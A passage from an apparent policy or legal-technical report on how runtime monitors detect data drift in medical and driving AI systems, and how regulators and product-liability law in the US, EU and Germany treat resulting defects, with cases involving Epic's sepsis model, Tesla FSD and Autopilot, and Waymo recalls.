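| Image properties | 41 | 161 | 150 | 39 |
| Model features | 40 | 162 | 66 | 21 |
| All three together | 97 | 105 | 311 | 82 |

The three monitors together caught about half of the errors, which sounds useful until one considers that they rejected 41% of all the images. Of the images they let through, the model was still wrong on about 18%, compared with 20% when it had no monitor. Only the check on the model's features did much better than chance. (The comparison is a little unfair to the ODD check, whose job is to reject conditions outside the approved limits whether or not the model copes with them.)

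The researchers then damaged the images. When they made the images extremely bright, the monitor of image properties caught every error, but only because it rejected every image. It did badly with a moderate blur like that of frosted glass. The model was wrong on 386 of every 1,000 blurred images, and the monitor caught 60 of these errors, fewer than random rejection would have. Presumably the blur barely altered the four properties the monitor measured.

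Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good answers for use in safety-critical systems. A real system could do better by combining many images from the same landing approach, and more elaborate monitors exist. Even so, these results give little support to the idea that a designer could simply have added a working monitor.

On roads, the conditions also interact. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used a program to learn the limits of their automated parking system from simulated drives. In certain light, the learned rules put the car outside its ODD above about 44 km/h, but back inside it above about 57 km/h if rain stayed below 1.84 centimetres an hour. Driving faster is unlikely to be safer, so the rule probably reflects gaps in the simulated data. An engineer has to review such rules before a monitor enforces them.

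### What a chart of sepsis alerts would have shown

The 2020 surge in sepsis alerts allows a rough test of process control on a deployed product. Wong and colleagues published weekly figures for the 24 hospitals combined. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 cases, the share of patients who triggered an alert each day averaged 9.0% and varied little. A common rule is to investigate when a figure rises more than three standard deviations above its average, which here means above 10.3%.

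The share was 9.4% in the week of the first case, 10.6% in the second week and 15.2% in the third. A chart would have shown a signal by the end of the second week and an unmistakable one a week later. Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after its first patient, so a chart might have prompted the pause a week or two sooner than the nurses' complaints did.

A chart of the raw number of alerts would have done worse. That number was slightly below average in the second week, because the hospitals were emptying, and it reached only the edge of its normal range in the third. Whoever sets up such a monitor has to choose the right measurement before knowing what will go wrong. This calculation also benefits from hindsight and data pooled across hospitals, and a single hospital's figures would vary more.

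Later studies of the Epic model suggest that each hospital needs its own baseline. In the 2026 evaluation by Wong and colleagues, Epic's new version performed better than the original at all four health systems. But the score at which it detected 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across the four, even though each health system had adjusted the model to its own past patients. An alarm limit copied from one hospital could therefore be badly wrong at another.

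Poor performance can also have causes other than drift. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* examined the original version of the model at two county emergency departments in 2023. The model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window, with a median warning time of zero minutes. Without an earlier measurement from the same departments, these results cannot show whether the model had deteriorated or had never worked well there.

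### Alarms without harm in chest imaging

Kore and colleagues used 239,235 chest X-rays from 2016 to 2020 to check whether their test would have detected the arrival of COVID-19. The test detected it after a delay, while the average AUROC of the diagnostic model, which covered 14 findings, hardly changed.

The alarm may still have been necessary, because an average over 14 findings can hide a decline in one of them. In the simulated shifts, the scores for individual findings moved more than the averages did. The diagnoses treated as correct also came from a program that read the radiologists' reports, which a new disease might have affected too.

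Kore and colleagues point out another way measured accuracy can stay flat while real accuracy falls. Suppose a model is right for 92% of men and 80% of women, and a hospital checks it every month on 90 men and 10 women, the same mix as its patients. The measured accuracy is 90.8%. If the hospital's patients change to 90% women and staff keep the old sampling plan, the measured accuracy will stay at 90.8% while the true accuracy falls to 81.2%. A test on the inputs would show staff that their sample no longer represented their patients.

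Badea and colleagues studied needless alarms in October 2026. They altered the internal features of two public chest X-ray models only in ways that don't affect the models' final step, so the diagnoses stayed the same. A monitor of the features raised an alarm in all six tests, and a monitor of the outputs raised none. Both monitors worked correctly, since only the features had changed.

They then altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, such as by blurring or rotating them. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of the tests and the output monitor in 52%. They measured harm mainly with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. The size of the change in the features did not predict this harm significantly better than simply using the average harm from other kinds of alteration. The shift in the average output probability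 predicted it much better. For the loss of AUC, however, a signal based on features was the better predictor.

The two models fell short of the study's own standard for accuracy, which weakens the results. The main finding also held for two more accurate models. When the researchers deliberately shifted those models' outputs, the feature monitor also missed the change in all six tests. A hospital that relied on the monitor could have investigated harmless changes and overlooked harmful ones.

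### From an alarm to a safe response

These tests take very little computing time. Once a model had processed 200 X-rays, each monitor that Badea and colleagues timed took at most about six milliseconds. It is harder to find out what an alarm means and decide what to do. Kore and colleagues note that no trustworthy automatic method yet exists for finding the cause of drift, and that hospitals need guidance on how to respond.

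Pausing or retraining a model when its data changes may be the wrong response. Michigan could pause its alerts because doctors can diagnose sepsis without them, but if the alerts were accurate, some patients lost a useful warning. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* studied models that predict deaths around the time of surgery. The patient data changed abruptly in the first wave and had nearly returned to normal after the second, although some changes in record-keeping remained. A model retrained quickly on the first wave would have been fitted to patient data that soon changed again.

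For a moving vehicle, the response has to fit into the time available:

time to detect + time to respond < time until harm

A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 16 metres to stop if it brakes firmly. If a worker stands 30 metres ahead, the monitor has about one second to raise the alarm. That is enough time for a three-frame filter, but the filter still lets through nine false alarms an hour, and braking firmly at each one would endanger the traffic behind. Designers can make the car slow slightly on a weak signal and brake firmly only on a strong one, though this uses up part of that second.

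A reasonable duty to detect must therefore specify which change the monitor has to find, how quickly, and with how many false alarms. "Investigate when the share of patients with alerts leaves its usual band for a week" meets that description, and a maker can test it on old records before release. A hospital product that lacks even this is hard to excuse. For concept shift, the duty can only require collecting outcomes and comparing them with the model's answers. Small hospitals would have to pool their cases.

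The evidence gives much less support to a general duty to catch every strange camera image. Monitors still miss many errors and reject many good answers, so a missed image is weak evidence of bad design. A maker has less excuse if its safety case relies on a monitor and nobody measured how many of the model's errors that monitor catches. Guérin and colleagues point out that developers can easily measure this with the labelled images they already have.

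## What vehicle regulators have treated as a defect

Since October 2024, American regulators have been investigating whether a runtime monitor in about 2.4 million Teslas is poor enough to make the cars defective. The monitor is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust blinds the car's cameras. The legal test for a defect long predates such monitors and comes from a dispute over pickup truck wheels.

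### Overloaded trucks and the Wheels decision

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 requires manufacturers to tell owners about safety-related defects. It defines "defect" loosely, to include any defect in "performance, construction, components, or materials". The House of Representatives added "performance", which was not in the Senate's version of the bill. As a result, a vehicle can be defective because of how it behaves on the road, even if nobody can find a faulty part.

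The leading case, known as *Wheels*, involved about 200,000 General Motors pickups from the early 1960s with a type of wheel that sometimes broke. GM blamed owners who had overloaded their trucks, for example with camper bodies. The government argued that a large number of failures was a defect whatever the cause, while GM argued that only failures in trucks loaded within the owner's manual limits should count.

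Judge Leventhal (1975), in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, rejected both definitions. He held that a vehicle is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation, which includes any abuse by owners that the maker could reasonably foresee. Failures from normal aging and wear do not count. If a part should last as long as the vehicle, the government does not have to show why it failed. The maker can defend itself by proving that the abuse was unforeseeable. The appeals court sent the case back for trial because the parties still disputed whether GM could have foreseen that owners would overload the vehicles.

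GM argued that it had set a weight limit and that owners were responsible for exceeding it, much as a maker might rely on a declared operational design domain (ODD). Under *Wheels*, a stated limit protects the maker only if the maker could not reasonably foresee that people would exceed it. GM itself made overloading more likely. Its plate on each truck gave the maximum weight as 7,500 pounds, although trucks with these wheels were rated at only 5,500 to 6,700 pounds.

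The decision does not directly address changes in the environment. The exception for wear probably would not help a maker whose camera fails to recognise a new kind of road barrier, because the camera has not deteriorated. But the maker could argue that an unforeseeable change is like unforeseeable abuse.

The number of failures does not have to be large. In *Wheels*, the government had sworn statements from 160 owners about 436 broken wheels, or about one for every 1,900 that GM had fitted. Broken wheels are easy to count, but a defect that breaks no part can be harder to prove. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), the government relied on circumstantial evidence that certain cars skidded because their brakes locked too easily. The court contrasted this with the physical evidence in *Wheels*, and the government lost. Software that misjudges a scene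 leaves no broken part either, so a regulator may depend on the car's logs to prove a defect.

### Updates, inattention and known causes

NHTSA (2016), the US road safety regulator, explained in an enforcement bulletin how it would apply the test to automated systems. It treats software and software updates as vehicle equipment. If engineers know the cause of a software hazard, a defect exists even before anything has gone wrong on the road. Whether a risk is unreasonable and justifies a recall depends on the harm expected in the future, and for a serious enough hazard, even a very small number of expected injuries can be unreasonable.

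The bulletin treats some of what an engineer would call poor maintenance as a defect. If software is expected to last for the life of the vehicle and the maker fails to supply secure updates, NHTSA may consider the resulting safety risk a defect that requires a recall. It may do the same if the maker expects owners to recalibrate a system in an impractical way. So a maker cannot necessarily avoid a recall by arguing that the original design was sound and only the maintenance fell short.

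The bulletin also says that a driver-assistance system may pose an unreasonable risk if it does not account for foreseeable situations in which an inattentive driver has to take over. During the consultation, a commenter proposed that manufacturers monitor their systems constantly, because some might show no outward sign of a defect. NHTSA left that option open but did not adopt it. The bulletin is guidance without the force of law, so a manufacturer could still dispute NHTSA's interpretation in court.

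### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a camera-based driver-assistance system. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the alleged defect as this software's failure to detect the deterioration and warn the driver appropriately.

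NHTSA opened the investigation after four crashes and has since identified nine, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect "common roadway conditions" that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

An alert that late is of little use. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h and its driver needs three seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking. The car covers about 83 metres in that time and roughly another 55 while braking firmly, or nearly 140 metres in all. If fog has cut visibility to 60 metres, a warning that depends on seeing a stopped vehicle ahead will always come too late, so the monitor has to warn about the fog itself.

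Tesla started work on an improved version of the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. Nine crashes is a small sample, so even if they were typical, the share of such crashes that the update would affect could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 70%.

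On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. This is the last stage before the agency closes an investigation or pushes for a recall, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report that puts the number of cars now covered at about 3.2 million. In July the agency sent Tesla 24 requests for information, set out in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It wanted everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considered relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras alone. It also asked:

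- which low-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise
- how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, alert the driver and disengage
- how many real and false alarms the monitor raised in testing, and how many problems it missed
- whether reducing false braking had made the system miss more real hazards
- why Tesla changed the alert for degraded vision from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime.

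Tesla had until 12 August to reply. NHTSA does not appear to have announced an outcome by early December 2026, so the defect remains an allegation.

Tesla could make some reasonable arguments. The driver is supposed to supervise FSD at all times and can usually see that it is foggy. Fewer alarms might make drivers take the remaining ones more seriously, which is why the FAA worried about false alarms in cockpits. Nine crashes among 2.4 million cars is a small number, and people also crash in fog without driver assistance.

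In its letter, NHTSA anticipates the first argument, noting that the circumstances of the crashes suggest that drivers may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD, or that they needed to step in. Even a driver who notices fog or glare cannot see how well a camera is handling it. NHTSA also lists public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including his claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether they are accurate. If foreseeable use decides the matter, as it did in *Wheels*, a company that advertises its system for bad weather should expect people to use it in bad weather.

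The small number of crashes is harder to interpret. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its own data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, so there may have been more than nine. A fair comparison with human drivers would also require knowing how far cars have driven on FSD in poor visibility. The agency asked for monthly mileage by driving mode but not by weather, so even a complete answer would not include this figure.

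The allegation is close to Koopman and Widen's view that a vehicle is unsafe if it cannot detect when it has left the conditions it can handle. But the allegation covers only a few named conditions, which NHTSA calls relatively common. A finding against Tesla would support a duty to detect fog and glare, but would have little bearing on a duty to detect changes nobody had anticipated.

### Waymo's recalls

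Waymo, by contrast, has reported defects itself, filing at least five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026 over road conditions that its robotaxis handled badly.

| Filed | Vehicles | What the robotaxis did | First correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out | New software in November 2025 |
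| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for flood water on faster roads but did not stop | Tighter limits on where and when they could drive |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove at speed into freeway construction zones | Restrictions on freeway driving, then new software |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | New software, which did not solve the problem |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | New software |

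According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the school-bus problem began with an August 2025 release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a bus, wrongly determined that they were in its way and moved off. Waymo detected the first known case through field monitoring on 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

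The correction may not have been enough. NHTSA opened a review of it on 9 November 2026 because most of the incidents the agency knew about had happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026). *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six, while Waymo said it had received no school-bus citations since March.

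The flood recall followed a single event. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that on 20 April 2026 an empty robotaxi on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. A better out-of-distribution detector would have made no difference, because the robotaxi detected the water but responded wrongly.

The June recall followed six occasions on which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area also drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the system failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo had approved these cars for freeways, and its remedy was to make them better at recognising and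 responding to roadworks. This suggests that roadworks were inside the operational design domain (ODD) and that the system handled them badly, although the filing does not describe the ODD.

Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, but its robotaxis entered closed lanes again. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that at least eight did so between 1 October and 6 November, and that three more did so days after an update meant to reduce the problem. California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes and was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

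One explanation is that closures vary so much that correcting for some leaves others unfixed, as one would expect from the heavy-tail argument. That might excuse a developer for not anticipating every layout of cones, but it is a weaker excuse for continuing to drive on freeways, because Waymo could have avoided all those layouts by staying off freeways, as it eventually did. The recall over hand signals is a better example of a rare combination. It followed a collision in which a robotaxi obeyed a police officer's directions and something then temporarily blocked the officer.

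### A smaller operating domain as an interim repair

On the day of the flood incident, Waymo changed its maps and added weather restrictions to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. The recall covers the driving system as it was before these "operational changes". Waymo could therefore remove the reported risk, at least temporarily, by narrowing the conditions in which its cars were allowed to drive.

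NHTSA accepted this only as a temporary measure. Its reply to Waymo, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), noted that the company had not yet supplied the final remedy and demanded an amended report. This caution makes sense because weather-based restrictions would not keep a robotaxi off a road flooded by a burst water main on a dry day.

If narrowing a system's operational design domain (ODD) can count as a repair, even an interim one, the defect is a mismatch between the system and the conditions in which its maker lets it operate. A company that decides where each of its cars goes can correct this mismatch more easily. Tesla could program FSD not to operate in fog, but only if the car can detect fog, and regulators are investigating whether it can.

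### Why these recalls prove less than they seem to

A recall is an administrative act, and Waymo's own safety board decided to file all three recalls from December 2025 to June 2026 without any court ruling. Recalls also cost Waymo much less than most manufacturers. It owns every affected car, so it has no other owners to notify, and it had already updated the whole fleet when it filed the school-bus recall. Waymo therefore has less reason to dispute the word "defect" than a company that has sold millions of cars, and its readiness to use the word is weak evidence that it would accept liability for an injury in court.

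The road conditions were not new, either, so although these cases are good evidence that regulators and makers class mishandled conditions as defects, they don't show how a condition that first appeared after release would be treated, which is a harder question. *Wheels* offers some protection to a maker that could not have foreseen how people would use its product. This protection would probably weaken once the maker knew of the new condition and could still send an update. The risk analysis for a recall concerns future harm, and NHTSA says in its bulletin that makers must deal with risks they discover after a product has been in safe use.

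China's market regulator has also treated poor handling of unusual situations as grounds for a recall. In September 2025 it announced that Xiaomi would recall more than 116,000 SU7 electric cars because their motorway assistance might not adequately recognise, warn about or handle extreme and unusual situations. Six months earlier, three people had died after an SU7 using the feature came upon motorway roadworks. Xiaomi's remedy was a software update. The description of the fault is far broader than any in Waymo's filings, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the update corrected it.

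## What product liability law treats as a defect

A recall does not determine whether the maker must compensate people injured by its product. If the environment has changed since the sale, the outcome of a compensation claim can depend on which date the court uses to judge the product, and on who controlled the product on that date. From 9 December 2026, European law will often use a later date than American law does.

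### From the 1985 directive to the new one

Under the EU's 1985 directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts consider when the maker put it into circulation. The directive also exempts makers from liability for defects that arose later and for defects that could not have been discovered, two exemptions that MedTech Europe wanted to keep. A maker that knew its product was becoming dangerous as conditions changed could therefore argue that the product was safe enough when it left the factory.

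The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) keeps the test of what people are entitled to expect but extends the period for which the manufacturer is liable. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control when it supplies or authorises components, updates or modifications. It also has control if it has "the ability to supply software updates or upgrades", directly or through another company, even if it never supplies any.

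Article 7(2) lists circumstances that a court must consider. Under point (e), if the manufacturer retains control after the sale, the relevant moment is when the product leaves that control. A car that still receives updates may not have left the manufacturer's control by the time of an accident. Point (c) covers the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale, so a manufacturer cannot easily avoid responsibility for behaviour that its model learned in use. Point (d) covers the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products expected to be used with this one, such as X-ray software used with a mammography AI.

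Article 7(3) keeps the old rule that the existence of a better product does not in itself prove a defect, and extends it to updates. But a claimant may use an update alongside other evidence, such as emails showing that the maker already knew about the problem.

### Presumptions and defences

The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Under Article 10, a court presumes a defect if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage, though drift seldom looks like an obvious malfunction.

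Another presumption is more useful in cases involving drift. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume that defect or link. The maker may rebut any of these presumptions.

The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the maker has. A company that never measured how its model performed in hospitals has little to hand over, and no court has decided whether that lack of evidence counts against it. If it does not, the companies that monitor least would be the hardest to sue.

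Article 11(1)(c) preserves the defence that the defect probably did not exist at the time of sale. A maker accused of missing a change would naturally use this defence, but Article 11(2)(c) removes it where the defect is due to "a lack of software updates or upgrades necessary to maintain safety" and this was within the manufacturer's control. The directive's preamble adds that makers have no general obligation to supply updates, and are not liable if an owner fails to install a safety update they supplied. But a maker that chooses not to update a product is liable if the missing update makes it defective and somebody gets hurt.

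The defence in Article 11(1)(e) applies if nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice held that in the 1985 version this means the most advanced accessible knowledge, not the industry's usual practice. A maker therefore cannot defend itself by showing that its competitors did not monitor their products either.

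The new version of the defence refers to knowledge at the time of sale "or during the period" of the manufacturer's control. Read literally, the "or" might let a manufacturer escape liability by showing that the defect was undiscoverable on the day of sale, even if researchers described it a year later. Courts will probably reject that reading because it would defeat much of the purpose of extending the period, but none has ruled on it yet. Member states can withhold the defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the 1985 directive.

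### Which products the new rules cover

The directive originally applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continued to cover those placed before that date, so neither would have covered a product first sold on 9 December. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025), published in the Official Journal in May 2026, changed "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". A model that a hospital bought in November 2026 will probably stay under the old rules, however many routine updates it receives.

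Member states have until 9 December to change their laws. Germany's government put a bill to parliament, but Belgium had not yet changed its civil code when a law firm described the reform for Chambers. A directive does not usually bind private companies until national law implements it. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person may have to ask the court to interpret the old national rules in line with the new directive, as far as their wording allows.

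### Germany's duty to monitor products

German courts have long dealt with later changes under ordinary negligence law. A manufacturer must monitor its product after sale, which includes following accident reports and research as well as answering complaints. If it learns of a danger, it must respond in proportion, usually with a warning and sometimes with a recall.

The duty to watch for dangers can extend to other companies' equipment. In 1986 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered the death of a motorcyclist whose Honda had a handlebar fairing from a different manufacturer. It held that those responsible for the motorcycle had to watch for dangers from combining it with such accessories. By the same reasoning, the maker of a mammography AI should pay attention to new X-ray software.

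But a manufacturer that has a duty to monitor its products does not necessarily have to repair them. In 2008 the same court rejected a claim that a manufacturer should pay for refitting dangerous nursing beds. A warning can be enough if it lets the owners protect people from the danger.

This is close to the upkeep view, because a maker can breach the duty even if the original design was faultless. Careful monitoring defeats a negligence claim even if the maker missed the danger, but it is not in itself a defence under the directive. The directive preserves national fault-based claims, so an injured person in Germany can bring both kinds of claim. The negligence claim is especially useful when the maker can no longer update the product.

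### American design defects and warnings after sale

American law varies by state, but many courts draw on the Restatement (Third). Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. A plaintiff who claims that a product was defective because it lacked a monitor must therefore describe one that the maker could have used. This would be difficult for a camera that has to recognise every strange object, because the monitor would miss many errors and raise many false alarms. A plaintiff could much more easily defend a check that a scanner is on a list of tested models.

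Some states do not require proof of an alternative design. In a Nevada case about the roof of a Ford Excursion, the trial judge declined to instruct the jury under the Third Restatement, which does, because Nevada had not adopted it. The jury awarded $4.5 million, according to CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*, a chapter of a legal casebook.

The state-of-the-art defence protects makers from comparison with later technology. A Florida statute requires jurors to consider the scientific and technical knowledge at the time of manufacture, not at the time of the injury. Lawyers use "state of the art" to mean either what was technically possible or what the industry usually did, and makers prefer the second meaning.

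The European defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect. If everyone knows that new scanners can cause a model to make errors, but nobody has found a remedy, an American maker could argue that no reasonable alternative design existed. A European maker could not use Article 11(1)(e), because the problem was known, and would have to argue that patients were not entitled to expect greater safety.

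Section 10 of the Restatement deals with warnings after sale. A seller must give one if a reasonable seller would, which requires four conditions:

1. The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
3. The warning can reach those people, and they can act on it.
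4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The official commentary describes constant monitoring as too burdensome for most sellers, unless they have reason to suspect a new danger. It makes an exception for makers of prescription drugs and medical devices, whom courts have traditionally expected to keep testing and monitoring their products. Not every state recognises a duty to warn after sale. Under section 11, a seller generally has no duty to recall a product unless the government orders a recall or the seller starts one and carries it out carelessly. An American maker may therefore meet its duty by sending hospitals a clear warning, even if it could easily have sent them a corrected model.

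### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known American verdict on an automated driving feature concerns a limit that the maker stated but did not enforce. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and reached down for it with his foot on the accelerator. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

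The owner's manual said that Autopilot's steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let drivers use it on a two-lane rural road. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) allowed the design claim to go to trial. The judge cited evidence that it was unreasonably dangerous to let people use Autopilot outside its operational design domain without training.

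The claimants argued that the car should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and braked for hazards outside its lane. They also said Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times in three months for inattention, and he often got it back by pulling over and briefly putting the car in park. The car could therefore detect some misuse but did little to prevent it.

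Tesla (2025) replied that McGee alone had caused the crash and that no car could have prevented it. It said that more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019 and that only one, a Cadillac with a different hands-free system, restricted it to mapped roads. The claimants saw the Cadillac as proof that such a restriction was possible, and pointed out that federal crash investigators had recommended one in 2017.

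Florida courts use two tests for a design defect. One is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. The other, from the Restatement, is whether a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the product's risks. In the Autopilot wrongful death case, the jury had to decide whether Tesla had sold the car "with a defect that was a legal cause of damage" to the claimants, as *Tesla loses Autopilot wrongful death case in $329 million verdict* quotes. It then had to divide responsibility between Tesla and McGee and set the damages.

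On 1 August 2025 the jury found such a defect and assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It put the claimants' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. The finding of "a defect" does not show which theory persuaded the jurors. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* infers that they accepted the arguments about unsuitable roads and driver attention, which is plausible.

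In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, which does not appear to have ruled by early December. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argues that the verdict makes Tesla liable for leaving out features that consumers did not expect in 2019. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that the punitive award exceeds Florida's cap of three times Tesla's share, or about $128 million. The appeals court could therefore reduce the award without overturning the finding of a defect.

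The verdict gives some support to Koopman and Widen's view that a vehicle should enforce its own operational design domain. But Card Sound Road had not changed, and the question put to the jury reportedly concerned the car as Tesla sold it. The jury did not have to decide whether Tesla should have noticed a new danger or corrected an older car by software update.

European law would also have treated McGee's share of the blame differently. Under Article 13 of the new directive, a third party's act does not reduce the maker's liability to the victim. If the directive applied to the same crash and the car was defective, the claimants could recover all their compensation from Tesla, which might then seek a contribution from McGee under national law. A maker that blames a hospital for poor maintenance would be in the same position.

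### What compliance with a standard proves

American and European courts give more weight to a manufacturer's breaking a safety rule than to its obeying one, although Florida is more favorable to manufacturers.

| | The maker obeyed a binding safety rule | The maker broke a binding safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive | The court considers this, but it is a defence only if obeying the rule caused the defect | The court presumes a defect if the rule was meant to prevent that harm |
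| Restatement (Third), section 4 | The court considers this, but it does not rule out a defect | The product is defective as regards the risk that the rule addresses |
| Florida statute | The court presumes that there was no defect, if the rule was meant to prevent that harm | The court presumes a defect, if the rule was meant to prevent that harm |

Voluntary standards such as ISO 21448 and UL 4600 are only evidence of whether a product is defective. Tesla relied on SAE guidance that lets the driver decide when to use a system like Autopilot, and the jury still found a defect. Compliance also proves less about drift than about most other dangers. ISO 21448 gives manufacturers so much freedom in how they monitor products in the field that a certificate would not show that a manufacturer checked often enough to notice a particular change.

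The monitoring duties in UN Regulation No. 185 and the EU's AI Act could have more effect once they are binding. If a maker ignores one of these duties and someone is injured because it missed a change, a European claimant will argue that the court must presume a defect. The maker could answer that the duty concerns its organisation, not the product's safety. No court has decided which argument is right.

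The US Supreme Court held in 2008 that federal premarket approval of a high-risk medical device blocks most state-law claims that the device should have been designed differently. A 1996 ruling gives much less protection to devices cleared through the 510(k) route, as most AI devices were, so their makers can seldom rely on FDA clearance to defeat a claim.

### A diagnostic model after a change of scanners

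Suppose that in January 2027 a company sells hospitals a program that finds 90% of lung tumours in CT scans. In 2029 several hospitals buy new scanners, whose images differ slightly, and the program then finds only 75%. It misses a patient's tumour, the radiologist relies on the result, and the patient gets treatment eight months late. The company had not tested the program on the new scanners or told hospitals to check it after a change.

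The first possibility is that the company can send updates over the internet. Under the EU directive, it then still controls the program in 2029, so a court can judge the program as it was that year. One can expect hospitals to use new scanners with the program. If the program needed an update to stay safe, the company cannot argue that the defect arose after the sale. It would also have difficulty arguing that nobody could have discovered the problem, because the 2023 mammography study had already described a similar one. The patient therefore has a strong case, even if the hospital should have tested the program too.

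The company's best reply is that it had no time to respond. If the scanners arrived on Monday and the program missed the tumour on Tuesday, patients were probably not entitled to expect an update by then. The directive sets no grace period, and no court has decided how quickly an update must follow a change.

In the United States, a company's ability to send updates does not in itself change the date as of which its product is judged. Under section 2(b), the patient would argue that in January 2027 the company should have included a check that identifies the scanner and warns the hospital if that scanner is untested. This would probably cost little, because CT images normally carry a label naming the scanner. Under section 10, the patient would add that the company should have discovered the problem by 2029 and warned its customers, whom it could easily identify. If the company warned them,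 it might avoid liability for failing to warn even if it never corrected the problem. Courts have not settled whether each update counts as a new sale, which would make the date of judgment later, or when software sold on its own counts as a "product".

If the company sold the program on a sealed computer and cannot update it, its control in Europe probably ended in January 2027, and it can argue that the program became defective only when the scanners changed. The patient would reply that the program was defective from the start because it depended on a particular kind of image and gave no warning when the images changed. This is a good reply because hospitals replace scanners regularly and Article 7(2)(d) covers foreseeable effects of this kind. In Germany, the patient could also claim that the company neglected its duty to monitor.

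Companies might therefore want to make their products impossible to update, but a court could treat the missing update path as part of the defect. It is also unclear when a company lacks the "ability" to supply updates. If a technician could visit the hospital and replace the software, the company might still have control. No court has interpreted the definition yet.

Removing the update path makes less difference to the American case. The design claim already concerns January 2027, and the patient could now propose an update channel as another alternative design. The company could still write to the hospitals, so section 10 applies much as before, though the hospitals' only option after a warning might be to stop using the program.

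With or without updates, the patient has to link the missed tumour to the change. Out of 100 tumours, the program used to miss 10 and now misses 25. If it still misses the original 10, the change accounts for 15 of the 25, so there is a 60% chance that it caused this patient's miss. That would usually satisfy an American court, which requires causation to be more likely than not. If the program still found 85% of tumours, the change would account for only 5 of 15 misses, or 33%, and the claim might fail although the program had clearly deteriorated. The threshold is reached when the program finds 80% of tumours, because misses have then doubled and the chance that the change caused any one of them is 50%.

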